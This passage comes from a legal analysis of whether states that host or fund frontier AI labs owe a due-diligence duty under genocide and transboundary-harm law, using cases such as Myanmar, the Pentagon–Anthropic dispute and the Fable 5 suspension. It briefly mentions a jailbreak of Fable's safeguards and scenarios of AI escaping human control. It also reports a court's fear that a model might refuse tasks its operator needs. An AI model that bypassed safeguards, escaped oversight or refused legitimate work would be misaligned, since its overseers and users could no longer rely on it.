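| Statements that may support a binding duty | Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Doubt that a general duty exists | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Call for states to develop the duty, or use non-binding language | Australia, Canada, China, Poland, Singapore |

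Japan's position is ambiguous. The post counts the common position of the African Union, which has 55 members, as significant support for a duty.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and belief in a legal duty needed to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation. Doubters also point to a 2021 report in which a United Nations group of experts from 25 states called its recommendations on the subject voluntary and non-binding. Among supporters of the obligation, the Netherlands acknowledges that states disagree, and Denmark expects the obligation to take firmer shape over time. Most states have published no position.

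The United States and China, the main host states for frontier labs, do not accept a binding general duty, and neither does the United Kingdom. France and Germany are more favourable. A custom can form without unanimous support, but a customary duty to supervise AI companies is hard to establish when the states with the most such companies have declined to recognise the broader duty it would rest on.

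These statements concern cyberspace, and a government that doubts states have a duty to police hackers might still accept one for AI that could cause mass deaths. The post acknowledges that states could develop a specific customary rule for cyber operations. They could do the same for AI, but neither rule would follow from the 2007 judgment.

### Whether the method can travel

Some lawyers who accept this view may still find the Court's reasoning useful elsewhere. A judge interpreting another duty of diligence could ask what the state knew, what lawful means it had, and how close it was to the people involved, without treating the Genocide Convention as the source of the duty.

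The closest scholarly support for applying the test beyond genocide comes from Mackenzie-Gray Scott's *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (2021). Primary rules tell states what to do, while secondary rules determine when a state is responsible and what follows from a breach. Most scholars treat due diligence as a primary rule, so it binds a state only where a particular rule calls for it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott points out that the International Law Commission derived several of its general articles on responsibility by drawing a common rule out of many specific ones. He proposes doing the same with due diligence, which could then help decide when states answer for the conduct of private people in any field. He presents this as a direction for legal practice, not as existing law.

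The *Alabama* arbitration award of 1872, which he cites, partly supports each side. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to attack American merchant ships. The case is perhaps the closest historical parallel to a lab, since a private company in one country made something that others used to do harm elsewhere. Britain and the United States agreed by treaty in 1871 that a neutral state must use due diligence to stop anyone fitting out such ships within its jurisdiction, and the arbitrators held Britain responsible. They added that this diligence should be proportional to the risk that a neutral state's failure would create for the warring parties. However, Britain accepted the rule only for the purposes of the arbitration, and denied that it had been law when the ship sailed.

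The arbitrators could adjust the standard to the danger because the treaty had already supplied a duty. A state's influence can likewise help set the standard once a treaty supplies a duty. Judges might well consult the 2007 test when deciding how much a state had to do under another treaty or a future agreement on AI. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* (2026) notes that under Article 59 of the Court's Statute a judgment binds only the parties to the case, although its reasoning can persuade later judges. The 2007 test reached the Myanmar case in this way.

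### Deadly accidents and genocidal intent

If the test stays within genocide law, most of the catastrophes people fear from frontier AI fall outside it. If a model controlling a power grid failed in winter and a hundred thousand people died, the deaths would meet neither of the two mental requirements for genocide by killing.

One requirement is that the killing itself be intentional. According to Aceris Law, the Court held in 2026 that this covers acts done with the purpose of causing death, or with knowledge that death was a likely consequence. An unforeseen failure does not qualify. A company that ran the system knowing it would probably kill people might meet this requirement, but there would still be no genocide unless somebody also intended to destroy one of the groups the Convention protects. A large number of deaths cannot replace that intent. The Court set no separate minimum number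 of victims for an act of killing, and treated scale as evidence of what the perpetrators meant to do.

The result is the same if all the victims belong to one people only because the grid serves their region. It is probably also the same if an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone. The Convention provides for punishing "persons", and no court has considered whether software could have the necessary intent. Even if it could, a system that killed all of humanity would not have chosen its victims for their group. The extinction scenarios that concern Druzin and colleagues are therefore probably outside the duty to prevent genocide, although they would be worse than any genocide.

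The 2026 ruling that a court need not find that a genocide occurred does not change this, because the state must still have known of a serious risk of genocide. A warning that a model is unreliable, or even that it might cause mass deaths, is not a warning of genocide.

People may use AI to carry out a genocide. Suppose an army's targeting software keeps selecting members of one ethnic group, and the commanders notice and continue to follow it. They could not blame the software for that decision. Akin lists selective targeting among the factors from which the Court inferred intent in Myanmar's case, and reports the Court's ruling that a military objective can coexist with an intent to destroy. A court would still have to find that such an intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence as a whole, which would mean ruling out carelessness or indifference as reasonable explanations.

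Genocidal intent may now be easier to infer. According to Akin, the six dissenting judges thought that the majority had diluted the standard by relying on the surrounding context. Cohen and Shany (2026) argue that the Court's approach in *Gambia v. Myanmar* makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections. If they are right, the test applies to more situations than it did in 2007, even on the narrow view. That view also becomes harder to defend, because it depends on a clear line between genocide and other atrocities.

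### The Myanmar military's Facebook network

The narrow view still covers a company whose service helps people commit genocide, and the best example so far concerns social media. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy organisation, summarises The Gambia's claim in *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. Citing an analysis by United Nations investigators, The Gambia said the Myanmar military had deliberately produced and spread hate speech against the Rohingya, particularly on Facebook, in the years before the 2017 attacks and during them.

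The ICJ examined the Myanmar military's use of Facebook in paragraphs 161 to 168 of its 2026 judgment. According to Aceris Law, it found that the military had organised a network that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat and promoted hostility towards them. The judges used this as evidence of the intent behind the killings, but in paragraphs 489 to 506 they rejected the separate claim that Myanmar had incited private people to commit genocide.

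The day before the judgment, the campaign group Myanmar Internet Project also blamed digital platforms. Its *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) calls the atrocities a reminder of what happens when platforms fail to prevent organised hate. The Court could not rule on Facebook, which is not a state, and it did not rule on the United States, where the company is based. The discussion below applies the 2007 test to the United States as analysis only.

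The American government's duty would have begun once it had reason to see a serious risk of genocide. Some evidence was public before August 2017. Myanmar's military had carried out operations against the Rohingya in late 2016, and in February 2017 the United Nations human rights office reported that crimes against humanity had very likely taken place. But the Court read these earlier events in the light of the later massacres, and a government in early 2017 could reasonably have feared persecution or mass expulsion without seeing a serious risk of genocide. Within weeks of 25 August, as hundreds of thousands of refugees reached Bangladesh with accounts of mass killing, it would have become much harder to defend not seeing that risk.

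The test depends on the danger of genocide, so the US government could not have delayed all action until somebody explained Facebook's part in it. But a court could hardly call leaving the network's accounts alone a manifest failure if nobody in government had reason to think that the military ran them. A diligent government would at least have asked Facebook what it knew. Some of the material was also openly visible, since Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the military's commander, had his own public page.

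The United States had much less influence over Myanmar's generals than Belgrade had over the VRS. It was far away and had not built or supplied their army. Its most useful connection was through Facebook, which the military relied on to reach the public. Robertson, a journalist at *The Verge*, described Facebook as the country's de facto portal to the internet and reported that the company had acknowledged the military's use of it against the Rohingya. Links of every kind can count under the 2007 test, so a service under American jurisdiction could reasonably be one.

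The American constitution severely restricts the government's power to order Facebook to remove speech. A state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law, but a court might still consider constitutional limits when deciding which measures were reasonably available. Without such an order, officials could have passed intelligence about the accounts to Facebook, urged it to hire more staff who read Burmese, or imposed sanctions on the officers in charge.

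Those steps would also have had to be capable of contributing to prevention. Soldiers under orders did not need Facebook to kill, but the posts may have mattered more to the civilians who joined them in attacking the Rohingya. In August 2018, a year after the operations began, Facebook removed the accounts of Min Aung Hlaing and other military figures. The removal shows that the company could act, but not that the government could have compelled it to act sooner.

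American courts became involved much later. In 2021, according to Robertson, a judge in Washington ordered Facebook to give The Gambia access to deleted posts, more than a year after the company refused to hand them over. The Gambia wanted the posts as evidence for its case, so even full disclosure could not have protected anyone in 2017.

On these facts, a claim against the United States would be weak for the period before 25 August 2017 and stronger for the weeks after it, when the danger was obvious. A claim would be stronger still against the host state of a lab whose model chose targets or tracked people in hiding, because such a service would contribute to the killing much more directly than propaganda does.

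### Allegations about cloud services in Gaza

Journalists and campaigners have made allegations of that more direct kind about Gaza. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Intelligence sources told the paper that the recordings had helped the military select bombing targets. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report and had stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

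Critics also object to Google's part in a 2021 cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google has said the contract is not directed at classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence.

Israel denies committing genocide, and the Court has not yet ruled. Even if the allegations about the companies are true, they would trigger the duty to prevent genocide only if there was also a serious risk of genocide. Mass surveillance and unlawful air strikes can violate human rights law or the law of war without being part of a genocide, and under the narrow view those laws govern such cases.

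If the risk was serious enough, more than one government might have had to act. The *Guardian* reported that Microsoft held much of the Israeli unit's data in the Netherlands. The United States has authority over the company and the Netherlands over the data centres, so each could have asked Microsoft what the unit was doing with its services.

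## The view that territory and jurisdiction, not influence, create the duty

On the third view, a state's duty to prevent harm comes from its legal authority, such as American authority over Microsoft or Dutch authority over Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands. A host state owes diligence over a frontier lab because the lab operates under its laws, and the state's influence affects only how much care it must take. A state that only invests in the lab has no authority over it, so it has no duty under this rule, even if the lab depends on its money.

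### Two judges who rejected the influence test

Two of the three judges who voted in 2007 against finding Serbia in breach of the duty to prevent genocide would have tied that duty to jurisdiction or control. Tomka (2007), in *Application of Genocide Convention (Sep. Op. Tomka)*, accepted that a state has an "unequivocal duty" to prevent genocide on its own territory, but had "serious doubts" that Article I requires it to act elsewhere. Article VIII lets a state refer a genocide to United Nations bodies but does not oblige those bodies to act, and he doubted that Article I required more of individual states. He also feared that a wide duty would imply that a state could lawfully take preventive action on another state's territory, when only action authorised by the Security Council is undoubtedly lawful.

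The majority limited the duty to lawful means, which largely resolves this last concern. A government can also vote its shares in a foreign lab without acting on foreign soil.

Tomka held in paragraph 67 that a state must also prevent genocide outside its own territory to the extent that it exercises jurisdiction there or "exercises control over certain persons in their activities abroad". A state whose army occupies a foreign province would meet the first condition, and one that commands a militia across the border would meet the second. He found no proof that Belgrade met either condition at Srebrenica, or that it knew in advance of the plan to kill the men. Without that knowledge, he reasoned, it could not have prevented the massacres. The majority asked only whether Belgrade should have known of a serious risk.

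Skotnikov (2007), in *Declaration of Judge Skotnikov*, argued that the duty depends only on territory, and that a state fails in it if genocide occurs on territory under its jurisdiction or control. He called the majority's reading "extraordinarily expansive" and objected that it replaced control with a "highly subjective notion of influence" that a court could hardly measure. He thought this reading might be a commendable appeal to the nations of the world but was not an interpretation of the Convention. He also based his vote on a separate ground, that the Srebrenica massacre had not been sufficiently established as genocide.

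Skotnikov's reading is lenient towards outside supporters but strict towards the territorial state. He held that the duty is one of result, so a state that had passed every law the Convention requires would still be in breach if genocide occurred on its territory. If the same rule applied to AI, a host state would be responsible for serious harm caused by a lab, however carefully it had supervised that lab. Those who base a host state's duty on jurisdiction usually want a standard of reasonable effort instead. They can cite the two judges for the link to jurisdiction, but the idea that a state's influence affects how much care it owes comes from the law of due diligence.

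Both judges also complained that the majority had ignored what the parties argued. Serbia said that the Convention applied only where a state had territorial jurisdiction or control. Bosnia's counsel said that the duty extended to foreign territory over which a state exercised effective control, legally or illegally, by taking on public authority there. Skotnikov concluded that the parties did not disagree about what the duty meant. But a court may interpret a treaty for itself, and Bosnia's position was less settled than he suggested. In a later passage, which Tomka quotes, Bosnia's counsel asked whether Serbia had exercised "functions, powers or activities" in relation to Bosnia that would have enabled it to stop the genocide, or at least to try. Paying and supplying the VRS could count as such activities, which would bring this question close to the test the Court adopted.

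### Gattini's criticism and the Court's reasons

Gattini (2007), a law professor at Padua, wrote in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* that the Court had "audaciously" separated the duty from any territorial link and replaced the traditional concept of jurisdiction with a "much vaguer" one. He found the Court's reference to a state's "particular legal position" obscure. The phrase might mean that a state has a greater duty regarding its own territory and people under its control, but he thought the factors of distance and political links already covered this.

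He also thought the judges ultimately felt they had to rely on the 1993 orders. But the test in paragraph 430 does not depend on such an order, so the lack of one affects how much a court would expect of a state more than whether the state has a duty.

Gattini thought that Skotnikov's charge of political motivation might go too far, and his article also includes evidence for the influence test. Lord Owen told the Yugoslav Tribunal that Milošević, fearing a bloodbath, had helped dissuade Mladić from taking Srebrenica in 1993. Gattini wonders why Milošević did not apply the same pressure in 1995. Nobody has shown that Belgrade had jurisdiction in eastern Bosnia in either year, so under Tomka's rule it would have had no duty under the Convention to prevent genocide there in 1995, even though its leader had helped restrain the same general two years earlier.

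The Court extended the duty beyond a state's territory partly because Article I contains no territorial limit, as paragraph 183 notes, and partly because of the Convention's purpose. Van den Herik and Irving trace the argument from purpose to the 1951 advisory opinion, in which the Court said that states had adopted the Convention for a purely humanitarian and civilising purpose, which they all had a common interest in achieving. If only the state with jurisdiction had to prevent genocide, the duty would often fall on the government committing it.

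Serbia's counsel, Ian Brownlie, had warned that applying the Convention abroad without limit would be "chaotic and extra-legal". According to van den Herik and Irving, due diligence supplies the limit, because a state is responsible only for a manifest failure.

They also use the International Law Commission's draft articles on crimes against humanity to distinguish two kinds of prevention. The first is a general undertaking modelled on Article I of the Genocide Convention. They describe it as a duty to rescue, which arises when atrocities are imminent or under way and has no territorial limit. The second is limited by territory and jurisdiction, and requires a state to take legislative, administrative and other measures so that the conditions for such crimes do not arise. They regard Skotnikov's reading as close to the second kind.

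Van den Herik and Irving do not apply the distinction to AI, but it suggests that jurisdiction and influence are suited to different duties. Testing a model before release, licensing its developer and inspecting its security are continuing tasks for a government that can make and enforce rules. An investor or a large customer cannot do them in the same way, but it could press a lab to cut off a dangerous user in an emergency.

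The Court kept the influence test in its 2026 judgment against Myanmar, as Akin reports, but Myanmar would also have had a duty to prevent under Tomka's reading.

### The 2001 articles on cross-border harm

Outside genocide law, the argument from jurisdiction has more support. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in other states. Their preamble refers to activities that states carry on or permit in their territory "or otherwise under their jurisdiction or control". The main duties fall on the "state of origin", where the activity is planned or carried out. That state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

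The state of origin has several procedural duties:

- It must require prior authorisation for the activity, and new authorisation for any major change.
- It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.
- If there is a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected. It then waits for their response, normally for up to six months, before deciding whether to authorise the activity.
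- It must consult those states, prepare for emergencies and warn them without delay if one occurs.

If these duties applied to a frontier lab, the host state would have to require the lab to get authorisation before training a potentially dangerous model, and to undergo a new assessment before developing a much more capable one. The state would also have to warn other governments if someone stole the model or the lab lost control of it. Prior notification would be harder to arrange, because people could misuse a model almost anywhere and the host state might have to notify every other government. The articles allow a state to withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, and governments with leading labs would probably use that exception often.

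In these articles, "control" has a narrower meaning than in company law. The Commission's commentary uses it for a state that in fact exercises authority without a legal right to do so, for example by occupying foreign territory. A financing state would therefore not become a state of origin merely by buying more shares in a foreign company, even a majority.

The articles cover only physical consequences, and the commentary illustrates this limit with a stockpile of weapons. The risk that the stockpile will explode is a consequence of storing it, but the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war is not. Criminal misuse of a lab's model resembles the use of the weapons in war. Damage from a model's own malfunction would be closer to the explosion, although it would still come from software rather than from the physical properties of what the lab stored. The articles therefore apply to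 frontier labs mainly by analogy.

The International Law Commission's articles on prevention also have modest legal status. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the United Nations General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles bind states only where they reflect customary international law. The core duty does so for environmental harm, as the 2025 climate opinion confirmed, but it is much less certain that every procedural step does.

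### When a company's acts become the state's

A financing state without jurisdiction could still be responsible if the lab's acts counted as the state's own. The Commission's separate text on state responsibility sets out three main ways this can happen.

The first is for the lab to be an organ of the state. A government department that trained models would be one, but a company in which the government holds shares ordinarily is not. A lab with other investors and paying customers would also fail the 2007 test of complete dependence, which even the VRS did not meet.

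The second route, under Article 5, applies when the state's law gives the company public powers. The commentary mentions private security firms that guard prisoners under contract, and airlines that carry out immigration checks. If a government authorised a lab to decide asylum claims with its model, those decisions could be acts of that government, but the lab's commercial sales to other customers would not be. Whether an act counts as the state's depends on the powers the company was exercising, not on the size of the state's shareholding.

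The third route is instruction, direction or control under Article 8. Owning a company is not enough, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even if the state owns all of it. The commentary cites decisions of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which settled disputes that followed the Iranian revolution. In one case, a state-owned oil company seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. When a state used its control of a company to achieve a particular result, the tribunal could attribute that result to the state.

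A minority stake falls well short of this. Suppose a sovereign fund holds 15 per cent of a lab's votes and appoints one of its nine directors. The fund can ask questions, argue and vote, but it cannot make the company act if the other shareholders disagree. A special right to veto a sale or relocation would increase the state's influence, but declining to use a veto is different from giving an order. The state would have to do more, such as reach a private understanding that the lab's managers would carry out its instructions, and the claimant would have to show that those instructions covered the conduct in question.

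The state is still responsible for its own conduct as an investor. If ministers told the fund to support sales to an army they knew was committing genocide, they could hardly avoid responsibility for that decision by pointing out that the lab made the sales. The question would be whether the state itself had aided the perpetrators, and the lab would not become part of the state.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) give some support for expecting more from states that invest in companies. They say that states should take additional steps to protect people from abuses by companies that they own or control, or that receive substantial support from state agencies. But the principles are not binding, and a minority shareholder may neither control the company nor give it substantial support. They are better evidence of good policy than of an existing duty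 towards people harmed in another country.

### A lab with links to three states

To compare the two views, suppose a lab is incorporated in state A, where its staff work. It trained its model on rented computers in state B, then moved the model to its own computers in A and sold access to it online. State C's sovereign fund holds the 15 per cent stake described above. Criminals in another country then use the model to shut down hospitals in state D. (The letters here stand for different countries from those in the earlier hospital example.)

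| State | Duty if jurisdiction is the basis | Duty if influence is the basis |
|---|---|---|
| A, where the lab is incorporated and works | Must supervise the lab, including its safeguards against misuse | Probably the greatest duty, because A can license, inspect and restrict the lab |
| B, where the lab trained the model | Must supervise the training, but has little to regulate after the model leaves | Substantial during training, small afterwards |
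| C, whose fund owns part of the lab | None over the lab's activities | Must use its votes, its director and any future funding to press for safeguards |

Neither column describes settled law for this attack. If State A owes diligence under existing law, the duty most likely comes from the territorial rules, and under both views State A would have to do more than the other states. It would have to show, for example, that it had required the lab to test for dangerous capabilities and respond to reports of misuse. Its influence over the lab could make the standard stricter, especially if officials were already working closely with the lab.

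B's position depends on timing. During the training, B could ask the data centre's operator who was using its computers and whether the model was secure against theft. If B had allowed thieves to copy the model and the criminals had used that copy, D would have a stronger complaint against B. But the lab moved the model away safely, and B had no power over its later sale. If the lab had continued to run the model in B, B could have ordered the operator to stop the service, and its duty would have continued on either view. When two states have jurisdiction over the same activity, the Commission expects each to comply, acting jointly where appropriate, so A could not refer every complaint to B.

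The two views disagree most about C. A lawyer for D might argue that the fund is under C's jurisdiction, so C must regulate how the fund uses its shares. This is the best argument for applying the territorial rules to C, but the dangerous activity is the lab's training and sale of the model, which C's laws do not govern, rather than the fund's shareholding. D would need a rule that public investment in a dangerous foreign business creates a duty of diligence, and the 2001 articles do not contain one.

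This has an uncomfortable result if the lab cannot afford its next model without further investment from C. C could refuse to invest until the lab improved its safeguards, which might work faster than waiting for A to pass a law. The influence test takes this power into account, while a rule based on jurisdiction leaves C free to ignore it. But under the jurisdiction rule, C can know its duties in advance. Under the influence test, a passive investment could become a demanding legal responsibility because other investors had left.

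Suppose the user is an army that relies on the model to find members of an ethnic group, and all three governments know of a serious risk of genocide. Under the 2007 test, A might have to order the lab to end the service, and C might have to press for this even though it has no jurisdiction over the lab or the army.

Tomka's rule could excuse A as well as C, because the killing would be outside A's territory and A would not control the soldiers. If the lab's staff knew of the genocidal plan and kept helping, A might have to stop them, because complicity is punishable under the Convention and they would be committing it on A's territory. But if the staff did not know, his opinion gives no clear reason why A would have to act, even if A's government knew of the danger and could end the service with a single order.

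## How much influence governments have over frontier labs

In the last example, state A could stop a genocidal army from using a model by giving the lab a single order. Most of the evidence on whether real governments have that kind of power comes from the United States. In 2026 its government pressured Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, twice in four months. The Pentagon failed to get Anthropic to change its terms for military use, but the Commerce Department later got two of the company's models taken offline within hours.

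### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

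In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

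Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, and would stop other agencies and its own partners from working with the company. Alternatively, it might treat Anthropic as indispensable rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on essential industries, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

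Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off access to the company's technology. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei sent him new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

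Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her calling it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for expressing disagreement. She also blocked Trump's order to the other agencies (Fortune, 2026). Lin (2026) delayed the injunction's effect for seven days and said the Pentagon could still replace Claude with another company's model.

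Relations then improved for a time. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the White House discussed working with the company on it. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment, permanently blocking the designation, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law Hegseth had used did not allow a ban on all business with defence contractors.

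The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to challenge this designation separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the designation depended on the company's conduct, not its motives. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks it considered necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

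On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

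Anthropic's host government, also the largest customer a lab could have, used almost every commercial threat available to it, but Anthropic kept its two restrictions. That counts against the idea that public contracts give a state great influence. However, the Pentagon was trying to remove limits on how the military could use a model. A government pressing a lab to add limits, or to drop a dangerous customer, would probably meet less resistance from the lab's managers and staff.

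The rulings are also narrower than they may look. Lin objected mainly to punishing a company for its speech. She did not consider whether the government could order a lab to stop serving an army committing genocide, and such an order would not depend on the company's speech.

The evidence about deployed models may matter more. The judge found it undisputed that once Anthropic had delivered a model to Pentagon systems, the company could not read users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. An army with a copy of a model on its own computers could therefore keep using it after the host state ordered the lab to end all dealings with that army. The order could still deny the army newer models and technical help.

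### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a safer version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Three days later the government forced it offline. According to the best evidence, Amazon prompted this, although officials made the decision and some had already wanted controls.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), relying partly on two sources familiar with Amazon, report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's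 models. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected the government to act against Fable in particular.

Other companies may have contributed. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites reports that other technology executives also warned the administration. Officials were also ready to act when Jassy called. The *Washington Post*, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Security officials were unhappy that Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links with China.

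The two sides describe the next day differently. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the administration had first begged the company for hours to co-operate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived just after 5 p.m., required government approval before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

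Under American export law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company therefore had to disable both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws, but it complied.

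The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of American export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter had a very weak legal basis because it relied on powers never designed for models that people use over the internet. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the controls.

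No court ruled on the letter, because Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that he had restored limited access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, citing progress in Anthropic's work with the government. According to DW, he lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Bove (2026) reports that Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

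The Fable order is the clearest evidence of a government's influence over a lab under the 2007 test. If the United States said it could not stop a lab from serving a dangerous customer, a claimant could cite Fable, just as the judges in the Tehran case looked at what Iran's police had done before. The American government could reply that its legal powers were doubtful and that the order worked only because Anthropic chose to obey it while objecting. That reply is weak when lives are at risk, since the government was willing to rely on the same powers over a software flaw.

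The suspension worked because the public used Fable on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the model for anyone to download, it could not have recalled the copies after receiving Lutnick's letter.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but the published accounts of the suspension do not describe it using its shares to get Fable withdrawn. It influenced events by finding a flaw and reporting it to the government, which had the power to act. A state that invests in a lab and has technical staff could do the same.

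### American laws and the White House accord

Lutnick used export law partly because the United States had no federal statute for reviewing frontier models before release. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring developers to report large training runs and safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California has since partly filled this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. International law treats California's acts as those of the United States, so any assessment of American influence should include the state's powers.

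The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes an executive order, signed ten days before the Fable suspension, under which developers may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. In August officials and the main AI companies met at the White House to settle how the government would review models, but according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the government did not publish the resulting framework.

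On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, including in biology and hacking, and tries to ensure that they do not break into other systems.
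- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord does not set a common testing method.

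The accord gives the government no new power, but it adds to the links between officials and labs, which count under the 2007 test. It also shows that the government regarded loss of control and biological or cyber misuse as real dangers. If one of these dangers later caused harm abroad, the accord would be awkward evidence for the United States. The government could show that it had taken some initiative, which Serbia could not, but a claimant would ask why it had relied on promises after showing in June that it could give orders.

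### China's hold over its labs

China hosts most of the leading labs outside the United States, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhipu. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Because the government approves these services before release, it can also refuse or withdraw approval.

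China also holds some shares that carry more influence than their size suggests. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Zhipu raised money in 2025 from funds backed by several Chinese cities, so China is both Zhipu's host state and a financing state.

Chinese labs often publish their models for download. The Chinese government could order a lab to stop publishing new versions or to close its online service, but it could not retrieve the copies already on computers abroad.

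### The European Commission's powers

The European Union (EU) hosts one well-known developer, Mistral in France, but its influence over American and Chinese labs comes mainly from their wish to sell there. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

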